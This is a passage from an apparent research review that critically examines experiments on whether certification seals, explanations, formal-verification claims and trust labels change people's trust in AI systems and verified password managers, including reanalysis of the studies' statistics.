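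If people don't understand a seal, a provider could explain the system to them instead. Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *Explained or Certified?*, randomly assigning 436 participants to four groups. Each participant told an AI "breakfast guide" about their preferences and restrictions, then received an explanation of the system, a seal, both or neither, and answered questions about understanding and trust.

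The figures below come from *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the paper by the consulting firm OwnYourAI. They may be unreliable, because the summary puts the seal's effect on trust at 0.00 in one place but lists averages that differ by 0.03 in another.

| | Seal only | Neither |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.86 | 3.89 |
| Perceived understanding | 3.34 | 3.35 |

If the four groups were about equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the seal's effect on trust runs from about −0.22 to +0.16 points. The upper limit corresponds to an effect size (d) of just over 0.2, so any benefit is probably small, at least for this seal on this system.

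The explanation raised perceived understanding by 0.24 points. People who read it also scored higher on a factual test, with 8.50 out of 11 against about 7.9 for people who got neither the explanation nor the seal (p = 0.004). People who received both scored 8.75. The firm's summary suggests that the seal may have drawn attention to the explanation, but the extra 0.25 points could easily be chance. Neither the explanation nor the combination raised trust significantly.

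The factual test improves on the robo-advisor experiment, which measured only how well people thought they understood. That experiment also left open whether the verified robo-advisor's label or simply the extra paragraph of text made people feel better informed. The breakfast experiment helps answer this, because a seal without an explanation did not change perceived understanding, while an explanation raised it. That fits the idea that the text made people feel better informed, although the two experiments used different systems and seals.

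People understood the breakfast guide better without trusting it more, which is not a failure. An accurate explanation should raise trust in a good system and lower it in a poor one, but people have no reason to change their minds about a system that performs about as they expected. The stakes were also low. A bad recommendation leads to a dull breakfast, so even a cautious person has little use for a certificate.

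Wischnewski is an author of all three of these null results, so they don't come from independent groups, though that is no reason to doubt them. The breakfast seal and the TÜV certificate for AI in the robo-advisor experiment were also new, so the results don't show how people would respond to an AI seal they had seen on dozens of products over ten years.

### What trust in the issuer can explain

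Tausch and colleagues draw on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion in which people can either think through a message's content, which takes effort, or rely on a simple cue. Users can respond to a seal in either way. Judging its criteria takes time and some knowledge of AI, but anyone can form a view of the organisation named on it. If most users rely on the name, the issuer's reputation should affect their trust more than what the issuer checked.

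The finding that people who trusted the issuer also trusted the AI system fits this account. But researchers cannot randomly assign trust in an institution, and some people trust nearly everyone, including certifiers and AI systems. To see why this is a problem, suppose half the participants trust the issuer, half do not, and everyone rates the AI system from 1 to 5.

| | Trust the issuer | Distrust the issuer | Average |
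|---|---|---|---|
| With the seal | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Without it, if some people are simply more trusting | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Without it, if the issuer makes the difference | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Under both explanations, the seal has no average effect, and among people who see it, those who trust the issuer score 0.6 points higher than those who don't. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to measure trust among people who see no seal and ask them whether they trust the issuer. If some people are simply more trusting, the seal is useless. If the issuer makes the difference, the seal raises trust by 0.3 points in the half of the public that trusts the issuer and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, so a provider could gain a lot by choosing an issuer its customers respect.

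A better test would randomly assign participants to see the same seal and text from either a respected institution or an obscure one, so that general trustfulness would be equal on average in both groups. A respected issuer might still make little difference, since even TÜV's familiar name did not help FinBot, though the disclaimer may have been part of the reason.

### Which features of a certificate matter

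*How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports two conjoint experiments that varied the certificate, with 203 German participants and both high-risk and low-risk scenarios. In a conjoint experiment, people judge a series of products that differ in several features, such as which organisation issued the certificate, how often it is renewed and which criteria it is based on. Because the features vary between products, researchers can estimate how much each one affects people's judgements without asking them directly.

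The usual measure of a feature's weight is its relative importance:

importance of a feature = its range ÷ the sum of all the features' ranges

The range is the difference in ratings between the feature's most and least popular versions. Suppose ratings rise by 1.2 points when the certifier is a state agency rather than an unknown firm, by 0.5 when checks are yearly rather than one-off, and by 0.3 when the criteria are detailed rather than vague. The ranges add up to 2.0, so the certifier has an importance of 60%, frequency 25% and criteria 15%.

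Those numbers are only an illustration, but Kahdan and colleagues found a similar ranking. The choice of certifying organisation contributed most to perceived trustworthiness. The frequency of certification and its criteria had a moderate effect, and a code of conduct or self-certification had hardly any. This is more direct evidence that the issuer matters than the 2024 seal study provides, because the researchers chose which certifier each certificate named.

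Importance depends on which versions the researchers include. If the example above offered a choice between two respected agencies, the certifier's range might shrink from 1.2 points to 0.2, and its importance would fall from 60% to 20%. The method also makes people look at features they might otherwise ignore. A participant who compares one certificate after another notices that the organisation changes, while a bank client sees one logo and may not read it. The results therefore show what people care about once they pay attention, and a certificate on an ordinary web page would probably have no larger effect.

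Kahdan and colleagues also varied what the certificate covered. In the high-risk scenario, people found certification of the AI application itself more trustworthy than certification of the development process or of the company's system for managing AI. In the low-risk scenario, certifying the management system appeared to work best. Most people would probably regard investing an inheritance as high-risk. If so, the robo-advisor experiment used a less persuasive kind of certificate, because it covered standards and processes rather than FinBot's results. A formal proof is about the application itself, which should count in its favour with people who know this.

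### Government, charity or company

Kahdan and colleagues' ranking shows that the certifier matters, but not which certifier people prefer. Blösser and Weihrauch (2024), in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, asked about four kinds of certifier: a government institution, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), a commercial third party such as an auditing firm, and the company itself, which would declare that it meets an industry standard. The 404 participants were a British sample, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. They watched a 90-second film about AI and read that the certifier would test each AI system against international standards for fairness, accountability, transparency and explainability.

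Each participant then rated one certifier for eight uses of AI, from 1 (very much disapprove) to 7 (very much approve). The uses were allocating social housing, distributing pensions, analysing safety cameras, predicting crime, reading medical scans, forecasting public health events, pricing mortgages and pricing insurance.

| Certifier | People | Mean approval | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
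| Government | 100 | 4.79 | 1.25 |
| NGO | 102 | 4.47 | 1.42 |
| Commercial third party | 100 | 4.19 | 1.72 |
| The company itself | 102 | 4.17 | 1.76 |

People approved of the government as a certifier significantly more than the commercial third party or the company (d of about 0.4 in each case). Its lead over the NGO was not significant, and the groups were too small to settle whether people prefer one to the other. Blösser and Weihrauch then compared the two non-profit certifiers together with the two for-profit ones and found that approval of the non-profits was significantly higher, by 0.45 points (d = 0.29). They chose this comparison after seeing that the differences between individual certifiers were smaller than in their pilot study, but the pilot had pointed the same way. Opinions also varied more about the for-profit certifiers, so a commercial seal may please some customers and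 put off others.

The government came out ahead even in Britain, which Blösser and Weihrauch chose as a hard test because they had identified it as the European country with the lowest trust in government. They also cite surveys from 2019 and 2021 in which people put governments among the institutions they trusted least to develop AI. People may reasonably think an institution is the right one to inspect an AI system even if they wouldn't want it to build one. If so, people's general trust in an institution is a poor guide to how its seal will perform.

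People clearly preferred the government to the for-profit certifiers in only two areas, health and safety. Safety covered policing and camera surveillance, and Blösser and Weihrauch note that a government certifying AI for its own police may have a conflict of interest. People's preferences therefore did not follow the certifier's independence either. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people credit the government with expertise in health and safety because it already regulates them.

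People also rated an outside company almost the same as the firm that runs the AI, although only the outside company provides an external check. The study's design may have contributed, since each participant rated only one certifier and read that it would test the system against the same standards as the others. By contrast, Kahdan and colleagues' participants gave self-certification almost no weight. Differences between certifiers were also larger in Blösser and Weihrauch's pilot, where 302 people rated every kind of certifier. People seem to care about independence when prompted to compare certifiers, but may overlook it when they see one label by itself. Clients usually see only one label, so a bank that awards itself a seal could do about as well as one that pays for an external audit.

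These results offer less guidance for financial advice, because no certifier had a significant advantage over another in finance. The two financial uses were also decisions about consumers, such as charging a higher price for a mortgage, rather than advice they could choose whether to follow. Approving of a certifier is a weaker response than trusting the system it certifies, and the main study had no group without certification. The study therefore ranks the certifiers but does not show that a seal from any of them would persuade someone to hand over money.

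### What practitioners and students add

For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom had built AI systems. The interviewees looked at labels that graded two image-recognition models on qualities such as accuracy and energy use. The labels were modelled on the European Union's energy labels for household appliances. One interviewee compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

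The 16 participants' trust in the label depended mostly on how usable it was and how credible they found the authority behind it. They disagreed about whether companies should certify themselves or leave it to a third party. Some may have accepted self-certification because an engineer who has the model can measure its speed and energy use and catch a company that exaggerates. Bank clients cannot check a robo-advisor this way. The participants' views may also not represent those of the wider public, since 11 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts and five had worked with at least one of the researchers.

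The more recent *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines AI-written study materials labelled with the name of the person who had checked them. Students relied on the label instead of checking the material themselves. They trusted the named person, whom they knew from tutorials, rather than the AI model. The paper warns that a stranger's name, or a label with no name, may not have the same effect.

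The students had a firmer basis for trusting the issuer than reputation alone, because they had watched their tutor explain the subject and could judge whether the tutor was careful. Almost nobody has comparable experience of a certifying body. A bank could offer clients something closer to it by naming the person who examined the robo-advisor and letting clients question them, though no experiment here has tested that with financial advice.

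*Verified, not generated* also describes how a trusted label can become misleading. A tutor with five hours a week for checking can spend half an hour on each of ten worksheets. If the university starts generating 60 worksheets a week, each gets five minutes, but the label and the name on it stay the same. An update to the AI model can also change the kind of mistakes it makes. Students who have learned to rely on the label may read less critically, so they are less likely to notice that the checking has got worse.

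The paper's remedy is a record of who checked what, and when. Users would probably take some notice of the date, since Kahdan and colleagues found that the frequency of certification had a moderate effect on perceived trustworthiness. For a robo-advisor, the record would also have to identify the software version.

### Whether a proof needs an issuer

In principle, a mathematical proof is the only assurance whose value does not depend on who offers it. But Tausch and colleagues point out that people without mathematical training find a proof as opaque as the AI system it concerns, so a client still has to rely on someone else to confirm that it is correct.

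She may still benefit from the fact that other people can check it. Tausch and colleagues describe seals with signalling theory, which deals with situations where one party knows more than the other. A bank knows how good its robo-advisor is, and the client does not. Displaying a seal is informative only if it pays for honest providers and does not pay for dishonest ones. A simple version of this condition is:

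c < B < p × L

- c is what an honest provider spends to earn the seal.
- B is the extra profit that the seal brings in.
- p is the probability that somebody exposes a false seal.
- L is what a dishonest provider loses if that happens, for instance in fines and customers.

If a seal earns a provider €2 million and being caught using it dishonestly would cost €20 million, cheating is unprofitable once the chance of being caught is above 10%. Below that, dishonest providers also have a reason to display the seal, so clients can't use it to tell them from honest ones.

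With an ordinary certificate, the chance of catching a false claim depends largely on the issuer, which has to inspect properly, return after updates and act against misuse of its name. With a proof, that chance can be high even if the issuer does nothing. When a bank publishes the network, the specification and the proof, a competitor or a doctoral student can recheck the claim and has something to gain from finding it false. The client is then protected by other people's scrutiny, much as she is when she uses encryption.

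That protection depends on the bank publishing its network, which it has commercial reasons to keep secret. If the bank shows the network only to an inspector of its choice, the client has to trust the inspector, and the proof has the same weakness as a certificate. The inspector's task is still easier than a certifier's, because rerunning a verifier leaves less room for opinion than judging whether a company's processes are adequate, although verifiers have bugs. Somebody also has to judge whether the specification is sensible, and for that the client needs an institution she trusts, even if the network is public.

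In the robo-advisor experiment, TÜV issued the certificate, while the bank vouched for the formal guarantee. Participants who could not assess a proof may have seen the verified FinBot as a product whose owner had declared it reliable. Blösser and Weihrauch's participants rated self-declarations and commercial certifiers about equally, which would fit the finding that the robo-advisor participants trusted the verified and certified versions almost equally.

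A direct test would vary both the type of assurance and its issuer. Participants would read about either a proof or a certificate, with the bank, TÜV or a financial regulator vouching for it. If lay people think a proof needs no one to vouch for it, changing the issuer should affect their trust in the proof less than their trust in the certificate. Research on issuers suggests that the issuer will matter about as much for both, and perhaps more for the proof, since people who understand a claim least have the most reason to look at who is making it.

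## Formally verified password managers

A password manager generates passwords for a person's online accounts and stores them in an encrypted vault that opens with a single "primary" password. It suits formal verification better than investment advice does, because a proof can guarantee things its users want. For example, a proof can guarantee that a generated password contains at least two digits, or that the program clears a copied password from the clipboard after 30 seconds, whereas no proof can guarantee that a portfolio will make money. Ordinary people should therefore be at least as likely to respond to proof here as anywhere else.

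For *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) conducted 15 interviews and surveyed 200 people. The software involved no AI. They conclude that users find formal verification desirable and seem more willing to use a password manager that has it. Their evidence is much stronger for desirability than for willingness to use.

### Fifteen interviews and a green lock

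The interviews come from a master's thesis, and Carreira (2021) describes them in detail. Ten people used a modified version of Bitwarden, an existing password manager, and five used the original. The modified version showed a green lock beside the vault, the primary password, the password generator and the clipboard setting. Clicking the lock opened a short explanation, which for the vault began "Your passwords are verified to be secure". A tutorial also introduced the lock. The prototype did not yet contain the verified code, and participants read that some verified features were "not fully implemented".

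One of the ten participants could explain formal verification beforehand. Afterwards, eight said they knew what it was, but only two of the ten explained it accurately. The rest described it in terms of security. When Carreira asked what the lock meant, five named formal verification and the other five said something about their passwords being safe.

Six of the ten people correctly identified the generator and the password storage as the verified parts. Three thought the proof covered the whole product, and one didn't know. With so few people, the true share who would overestimate the proof's coverage could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even if this mistake is fairly rare, it matters because a proof that the generator follows its rules doesn't protect against an attacker who reads the vault. Someone who thinks the whole product is proven may store a bank password there with more confidence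 than the evidence justifies, and Carreira warns of a false sense of security.

The participants had some excuse for their misunderstanding, because the lock appeared on most of the screens that their tasks took them to. One said, "I saw the icon in several places". A user has to notice where the lock is missing to work out what the proof doesn't cover. The pop-up also described their passwords as "secure", so the prototype encouraged them to equate verification with security. *On Usable Security and Verified Password Managers* (Carreira, 2021), a shorter account of the interviews, lists the lock's appearance, the descriptions and the everyday meaning of "formal verification" as possible sources of bias.

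The ten participants also rated their trust in password managers, and in formally verified ones, from 1 to 5. Verified ones scored 0.8 points higher on average (p = 0.047), or eight points in total. One person gave ordinary password managers a 1 and verified ones at least a 4, as everyone did, so at least three of the eight points came from that person. The participants also came from the researchers' network and knew by then that verification was the project's selling point.

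The five people who used the original Bitwarden aren't a useful comparison group. They answered no questions about verification, and their version also lacked the tutorial and improved help texts, which could explain any difference in how safe the two groups felt.

### What 200 people said they wanted

The survey's participants, recruited through Prolific, had an average age of 26. After reading a short introduction to password managers, they rated how far they agreed that each of seven features would make them "more willing" to use one. The survey described a product that is "mathematically correct" and added that "its features are as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", but avoided the term "formal verification".

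| A password manager that… | Agreed or strongly agreed |
|---|---|
| is easy for beginners to use | 87.0% |
| is mathematically correct | 86.5% |
| comes from a trustworthy, familiar company | 81.5% |
| is free | 78.0% |
| has a certificate from the "Password Manager Security Group" | 76.5% |
| has tutorials or help pages | 73.5% |
| is inexpensive | 69.0% |

Carreira and colleagues made up the Password Manager Security Group to test whether people would approve of anything that sounded good.

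The seven features differed significantly overall, but most pairs of features did not, and the paper does not list the exceptions. The methods section names a test for repeated answers from the same people, while the results section names one for separate groups, so it is unclear which the researchers ran. The test for separate groups would tend to miss real differences here.

The published percentages allow a rough test of the gap between the proof and the invented certificate. They correspond to 173 people who agreed about the proof and 153 who agreed about the certificate. Even if these two groups overlapped as little as possible, a test for paired answers gives a p-value below 0.03. But seven features make 21 pairs, and a standard correction for that many comparisons lowers the threshold to about 0.002. The paper does not report the actual overlap, which determines whether the gap would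 meet that threshold. More people probably did agree about the proof than about the certificate, by a modest margin, but the proof's five-point lead over a familiar company could easily be chance.

The wording may explain some of the lead. Participants read in the item about proof that the product was trustworthy, while the item about the certificate named an organisation they had never heard of and gave no details of what it had checked. The item about proof also extended the guarantee to the product's "features" in general, the same mistake three of the interviewees made. A narrower, more realistic claim, such as "the password generator always follows the rules you set", might well have done worse.

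### "Mathematics doesn't lie"

The survey then asked people to explain their answer about mathematical correctness. Two researchers sorted the 198 usable replies into categories, and a reply could fall into several.

The most common single reason was the use of mathematics, which 67 people mentioned (35% by the paper's count). One wrote that "mathematics doesn't lie". More than half of the participants mentioned security in some form, such as stronger passwords or safer storage, and 39 said they would trust the product more. Only 14 said the product would behave more predictably or have fewer bugs, which of these reasons is the closest to what a proof provides. Another 30 did not understand the question or the term "mathematically correct".

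These replies are weaker evidence than they look, because the question repeated the phrase "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" before asking for reasons. Someone who answers that they like mathematics, or that the product sounds trustworthy, may just be repeating the question's wording. People also weren't asked why they had approved of the invented certificate. If they had given equally confident reasons for that, such as "experts have checked it", the replies about mathematics would have been weaker evidence of a considered view of proof.

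Still, the replies are consistent with the interviews. People like the idea of a proof mainly because they associate it with certainty and safety, and few have a particular guarantee in mind.

### Which failures would drive people away

In the last part of the survey, participants imagined eight failures and said whether each would make them stop using a password manager.

| Failure | Would stop |
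|---|---|
| An attacker gets every password in the vault | 96.0% |
| Generated passwords share a pattern, and an attacker predicts one | 92.5% |
| An attacker learns the primary password | 86.5% |
| The clipboard isn't cleared, and an attacker learns a password | 83.0% |
| Autofill exposes a password to an attacker | 79.0% |
| The backup turns out to be incomplete (two versions) | 76.0% and 70.5% |
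| A generated password lacks the digits the user asked for | 54.5% |

People minded leaks more than lost passwords, and they minded a badly formed password least. (One passage in the paper calls unpredictable passwords the least important feature, but its table puts them second.) Carreira and colleagues take the answers as a sign that users value the guarantees formal verification can give, but the question was about failures, not proofs. A person who would leave a password manager after a leak may not care whether a proof, a good audit or a careful programmer prevents the leak. A proof about the software also can't prevent every such failure, since an attacker can learn a primary password by watching somebody type it.

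The list contained only software failures, but people may also reject a program because it is awkward to use. Arias Cabarcos and Mayer, in *‘The more accounts I use, the less I have to think’*, describe poor usability as a major obstacle for the many people who avoid password managers. A proof that the software works correctly would not remove that obstacle.

Carreira and colleagues recommend that developers find out which features users care about most, partly because verification is expensive. Existing proofs show why this could be useful. Grilo, Campos and colleagues (2022) verified a password generator and built a prototype that makes Bitwarden produce only passwords that meet the chosen rules, but participants were least bothered by passwords that broke those rules. They cared far more about unpredictability, which Carreira and colleagues say this line of work has also tackled, and most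 about the vault. Developers also need to consider how likely each feature is to fail. If the vault's encryption code is already mature and the autofill code is full of bugs, verifying autofill may prevent more leaks.

Their other two recommendations are to familiarize users with formal verification by describing its concrete consequences instead of the theory, and to avoid overstating what it does. The second is harder to follow than it sounds. These researchers knew the difference between "verified" and "secure" and revised their texts over several rounds, but they still wrote "verified to be secure" in the prototype and "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof" in the survey.

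### Are people more willing to use a verified product?

In *Studying Users' Willingness to Use a Formally Verified Password Manager*, Carreira (2022) planned the survey to test, on a large scale, the interview finding that verification makes people more willing to use a password manager. The survey could not test this because all 200 participants rated the same list and nobody judged a product without the proof. A simple experiment could have tested it by giving half of the participants a description of a password manager that mentions a proof, giving the other half the same description without it, and asking everyone how likely they were to install the product.

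The list also contained only attractive features, and at least 69% of people approved of each one. They did not have to give up anything in return, but a real verified password manager may cost more or lack a feature that an unverified one has. The survey does not show what people would give up for the proof.

The invented certifier was a clever check, but the paper does not follow up on the result. If 76.5% of people approve of a body that doesn't exist, then most of the 86.5% who approve of a proof may be responding to the general idea of assurance, and only the ten-point difference might be specific to proof. Approving of the invented certifier was reasonable, because people had no reason to suspect that the researchers had made it up, and most couldn't name a genuine certifier of password managers either.

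What people say about password managers is an unreliable guide to what they do. In Carreira and colleagues' survey, just over half of the participants said they did not use one, yet 67% of those people saved passwords in their browser when it offered, which amounts to using one. In the same survey, 78% said that a free product would make them more willing. *Replication*, a survey of 437 people at a private US university, found that only 15% had adopted the password manager the university offered for free. The two figures don't contradict each other, because 94% of the people surveyed at the university already used some password manager and only 35% knew about the offer. But they show that many other factors affect whether people act on a feature they find attractive.

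Carreira and colleagues posted their paper in April 2025 and presented it at the 23rd International Conference on Software Engineering and Formal Methods. The conference abstract of *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?* gives the same two samples and the same conclusion, that users see formal verification as desirable. The data support that wording, which is more careful than the title's question about willingness.

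### Approval without a measurable effect

In the survey, 86.5% of people welcomed a proof, yet a formal guarantee made no measurable difference to trust in a robo-advisor. Part of the explanation is that the survey counted how many people would be more willing, not how much more willing they would be. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of installing a password manager, and a proof raises that chance to 31% for the 86.5% who approve of it. They would all have answered truthfully, but installations would rise by less than one percentage point. An experiment would need more than 40,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

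The survey question also drew attention to the proof, which people using a product may barely notice. All ten interviewees with the modified Bitwarden went through a tutorial, but only three clicked on the lock. One who didn't click said the label already "said it was verified".

People may also value a property highly and still learn nothing from being told about it. Almost everyone would agree that working brakes make them more willing to buy a car, but a sticker saying "working brakes" would sell few cars, because buyers assume that every car has them. Many customers probably assume that a bank's software does what the bank designed it to do, so a proof of this would not increase their trust. The survey could have tested this by asking people how likely an ordinary password manager is to contain a serious error.

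Finally, the two groups of participants read different claims about different products. Survey participants were promised features as reliable as mathematics, with no caveat, whereas the bank's client read a warning about what the guarantee did not cover. Correct code also matters more to the quality of a password manager than to the quality of investment advice. Proof may therefore affect people's choice of password manager without affecting their choice of financial adviser, but nobody has yet run the experiment on password managers that would show this.

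## Experiments in which a certification label raised trust

Unlike the robo-advisor experiment, some experiments have found that a label can make people trust an AI system more. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) report an early one in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. They interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302 in Switzerland, a sample that matched the census by age and gender.

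The survey used an existing label, the Digital Trust Label, which the non-profit Swiss Digital Initiative foundation awards to digital services that pass an outside audit against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. Each participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated both uses from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and rated both again as if the AI had earned it.

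| | Before the label | Average rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

All four rises are statistically significant, and they were larger when the stakes were high. The paper doesn't test the difference between high and low stakes, but the spreads it reports suggest there is one. The evidence is stronger for willingness (p of about 0.007 if each person's two changes were unrelated) than for trust (about 0.05).

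Participants could easily guess what the researchers expected, though. Before the second rating, the survey asked whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, and 71% said yes. Anyone who said yes would have looked inconsistent if they then repeated their first rating. No group rated the AI twice without a label, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the label. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the sample, although the researchers designed and analysed the study independently.

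The interviewees mostly liked the label but had doubts about its content. Eleven of the 12 said the security criteria covered what they had in mind, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction". One called the criteria "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Some pointed out that the label included no accuracy figures and could encourage "blind trust" in a system that is often wrong. In the survey, 55% said the label addressed their concerns about AI.

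### Three experiments with a control group

De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments in which some people rated an AI system with a label and others rated the same system without one. The main system, a fictional one called MyJob, decides whether a job applicant gets an interview. Participants imagined applying for a job, then used seven-point scales to rate their trust in the system's ability ("MyJob is competent"), their trust in its goodwill and integrity ("MyJob cares about my well-being") and their intention to use it.

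The researchers recruited unpaid participants for the first two experiments through social media and direct messages. Most lived in Germany, and their average age was 28. For the third experiment, the researchers used Prolific to recruit a UK sample meant to be representative by age, gender and ethnicity, with an average age of 47. The simple label came with an explanation of what it meant. The detailed one also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI that a European Commission expert group published in 2019.

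The table shows how many points each label added, compared with no label.

| Experiment | People | Label | Ability | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | Simple | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 (0.61 to 1.59) |
| Second | 232 | Simple | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 (1.93 to 2.48) |
| Second | 232 | Detailed | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 (2.16 to 2.75) |
| Third | 846 | Detailed | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.55 (0.24 to 0.82) |

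The second experiment's results are hard to believe. The published standard errors imply that its effect on intention had a d of about 2.5. With an effect that large, a random person who saw the simple label would have about a 96% chance of reporting a higher intention than a random person who saw none. The first experiment used the same label, system and kind of recruitment, but its d was about 0.8. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference (p of about 0.0001), which de Almeida and colleagues do not discuss. People who recognise the sender of a direct message may try to give helpful answers, but that applies to both experiments.

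The third experiment deserves the most weight because it is the largest and has the broadest sample. Its headline figure of 0.55 is the label's estimated effect for the low-stakes system, a music recommender called MyMusic, because the statistical model has a separate term for the label's extra effect when stakes are high. Adding that extra 0.17 gives about 0.72 for MyJob, the high-stakes system. Across both systems, average intention was 4.04 with the label and 3.40 without it, a difference of 0.64 points and a d of about 0.43. This is a respectable effect, but even the 0.72 for MyJob is less than a third of the same label's effect on the same system in the second experiment.

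According to the paper's abstract, the detailed label increased intention more than the simple one did. In the second experiment, the detailed label raised trust by a further 0.55 points for ability and 0.41 for goodwill and integrity. The gap for intention was only 0.25 points. The paper reports no test of that gap, but the published figures imply a p-value of about 0.08. It is also unclear whether people responded to the seven requirements or just to a fuller, more official-looking label. A label with seven reassuring but empty phrases, similar to the invented certifier in the password-manager survey, would be a useful check.

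The title also says that labels "increase adoption through trust". When the analysis holds trust constant, the label's effect on intention is no longer significant in the first and third experiments. This fits the idea that the label raises trust, which then raises intention. But participants answered the questions about trust and intention in the same sitting, and a label that made them feel generally positive about MyJob would produce the same pattern. De Almeida and colleagues also conclude that labels work mainly through trust in the system's ability, but they found no significant difference between the two kinds of trust as routes to intention in any of the three experiments.

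### Do higher stakes make a label more useful?

De Almeida and colleagues expected the label to raise trust and intention more for MyJob than for MyMusic, as the Swiss survey suggested, but the difference was not significant for either measure. They say this contrasts with earlier research and suggest that one label could serve every kind of product.

The two studies are compatible. In the Swiss survey, the label raised willingness to use by 3.8 points more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones on a scale of 0 to 100, or about 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. The third experiment's estimate is 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to +0.56, so it fits the Swiss result about as well as it fits no difference. The gap in stakes was also modest. Participants rated how consequential the system would be for them at 4.3 out of 7 for MyJob and 3.0 for MyMusic. An imaginary job application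 may not have felt very serious to the 15% of the sample who were retired.

### What one system's label does to the next system

In the third experiment, every participant rated two systems. One group saw a label on the first system only, and the other group saw no labels. The second system was either MyUni, which screens university applicants, or MySeries, which recommends television series. Because neither group saw a label on the second system, any difference in how they rated it should come from the label on the first. Researchers call such a difference a spillover effect.

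| | First system, with label | First system, no label | Second system, after a label | Second system, no label seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability | 5.06 | 4.27 | 3.92 | 4.21 |
| Trust in goodwill and integrity | 4.69 | 3.75 | 3.53 | 3.66 |
| Intention to use | 4.04 | 3.40 | 3.03 | 3.32 |

People who had seen a label trusted the unlabelled system's ability less, by 0.30 points, and were less inclined to use it, by 0.29 points (d of about 0.2 for each). Their trust in its goodwill and integrity fell by a smaller amount, which was not significant (p = 0.09). The label raised people's intention to use the labelled system by 0.64 points and lowered their intention to use the unlabelled one by 0.29 points, so the drop made up nearly a third of the labelled system's combined advantage.

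The size of this spillover is uncertain because half of the participants saw the systems in reverse order, and the paper does not make clear whether the label moved to whichever system came first. If it stayed on MyJob and MyMusic, half of the label group rated the unlabelled system before seeing any label, and the effect on the rest could be about twice as large. The paper reports no significant differences by order, which fits better with the label having moved.

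Whether users should trust an unlabelled system less depends on how common the label is. Suppose that 60 out of 100 AI systems deserve trust and that certifiers label only deserving ones. If half of the 60 have a label, 30 of the 70 unlabelled systems deserve trust. That is 43%, down from 60%, so a careful user should be warier of them. If only five have a label, 55 of the 95 unlabelled systems deserve trust, or 58%, and the missing label is almost no reason for doubt. The second case is closer to real life, because no AI label has official international acceptance yet. If users distrust unlabelled systems anyway, a good system from a small company that can't afford an audit could lose customers for no good reason.

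Scharowski and colleagues note that users can't tell whether a missing certificate means that the system failed its audit or that nobody has audited it. A label with several levels avoids this problem, because a poor system gets a low grade. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) tested a traffic-light label of this kind on fictional smart fridges and voice assistants with 100 people. Higher grades raised trust, intention to use and the price people thought the product was worth. Participants rated products with no label about the same as products with a middle grade, so a low grade can reduce trust in a bad product, which a pass-only certificate cannot do.

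### Why label studies disagree

Some difference between the experiments, not chance, must explain why these labels raised trust when the robo-advisor's certificate and the breakfast guide's seal did not. Those two results are consistent with gains in trust of at most about d = 0.13 and d = 0.2, respectively. In the UK sample, the label raised trust in ability by about d = 0.66 and trust in goodwill and integrity by about d = 0.81.

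The label still raised trust and intention in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, which used a much broader sample than the convenience samples in the first two. Unusual participants therefore cannot fully explain the label's effects, though they may explain why the earlier effects were larger. The third experiment also changed other things, so the fall from 2.46 to 0.72 for MyJob does not show how much the sample contributed.

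One of those changes was the wording of the comparison. In the third experiment, participants without a label read that some AI systems had been certified as trustworthy and that this one "has not received a certification label", because the researchers wanted everyone to know that such labels existed. A job applicant may take that sentence as a warning, in which case the gap between the groups reflects both the benefit of having a label and the harm of being told there is none. The bank's client with the unassured FinBot read nothing about missing certificates. Pfeuffer's participants treated silence as a middle grade, so an explicit "has not" plausibly counts as worse.

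This wording cannot explain the results of the first two experiments, where the control group saw no label and the effects were larger. It may have influenced the third experiment, but that is conjecture. Adding a group that read nothing about certification would show whether it did.

The bank's disclaimer is another plausible but untested explanation, since the participants in de Almeida and colleagues' research read no such warning. It would explain only the robo-advisor result, unless the seals in the other two studies that found no effect came with similar warnings.

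A small experiment could test this by showing FinBot with and without the certificate, and with and without the disclaimer. If the certificate alone raised trust by d = 0.66 and the disclaimer removed the whole gain, four groups of about 72 people (288 in total, a little over half of the original sample) would give 80% power to detect the disclaimer's effect. Detecting a disclaimer that removed only half of the gain would take about four times as many people.

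The difference in what the researchers measured explains at most part of the disagreement between the results. The bank's clients said how much money they would hand over, while MyJob's applicants rated statements such as "I will use AI systems like MyJob in the future". Applicants can agree with such a statement without committing to anything, and it is an odd thing to ask them because the employer decides whether to use the system. But the difference between intention and money cannot explain the disagreement about trust, because certification did not raise FinBot's questionnaire scores for trust either. The experiment did not test whether the UK participants' higher intentions would lead to real use.

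### The trust tipping point

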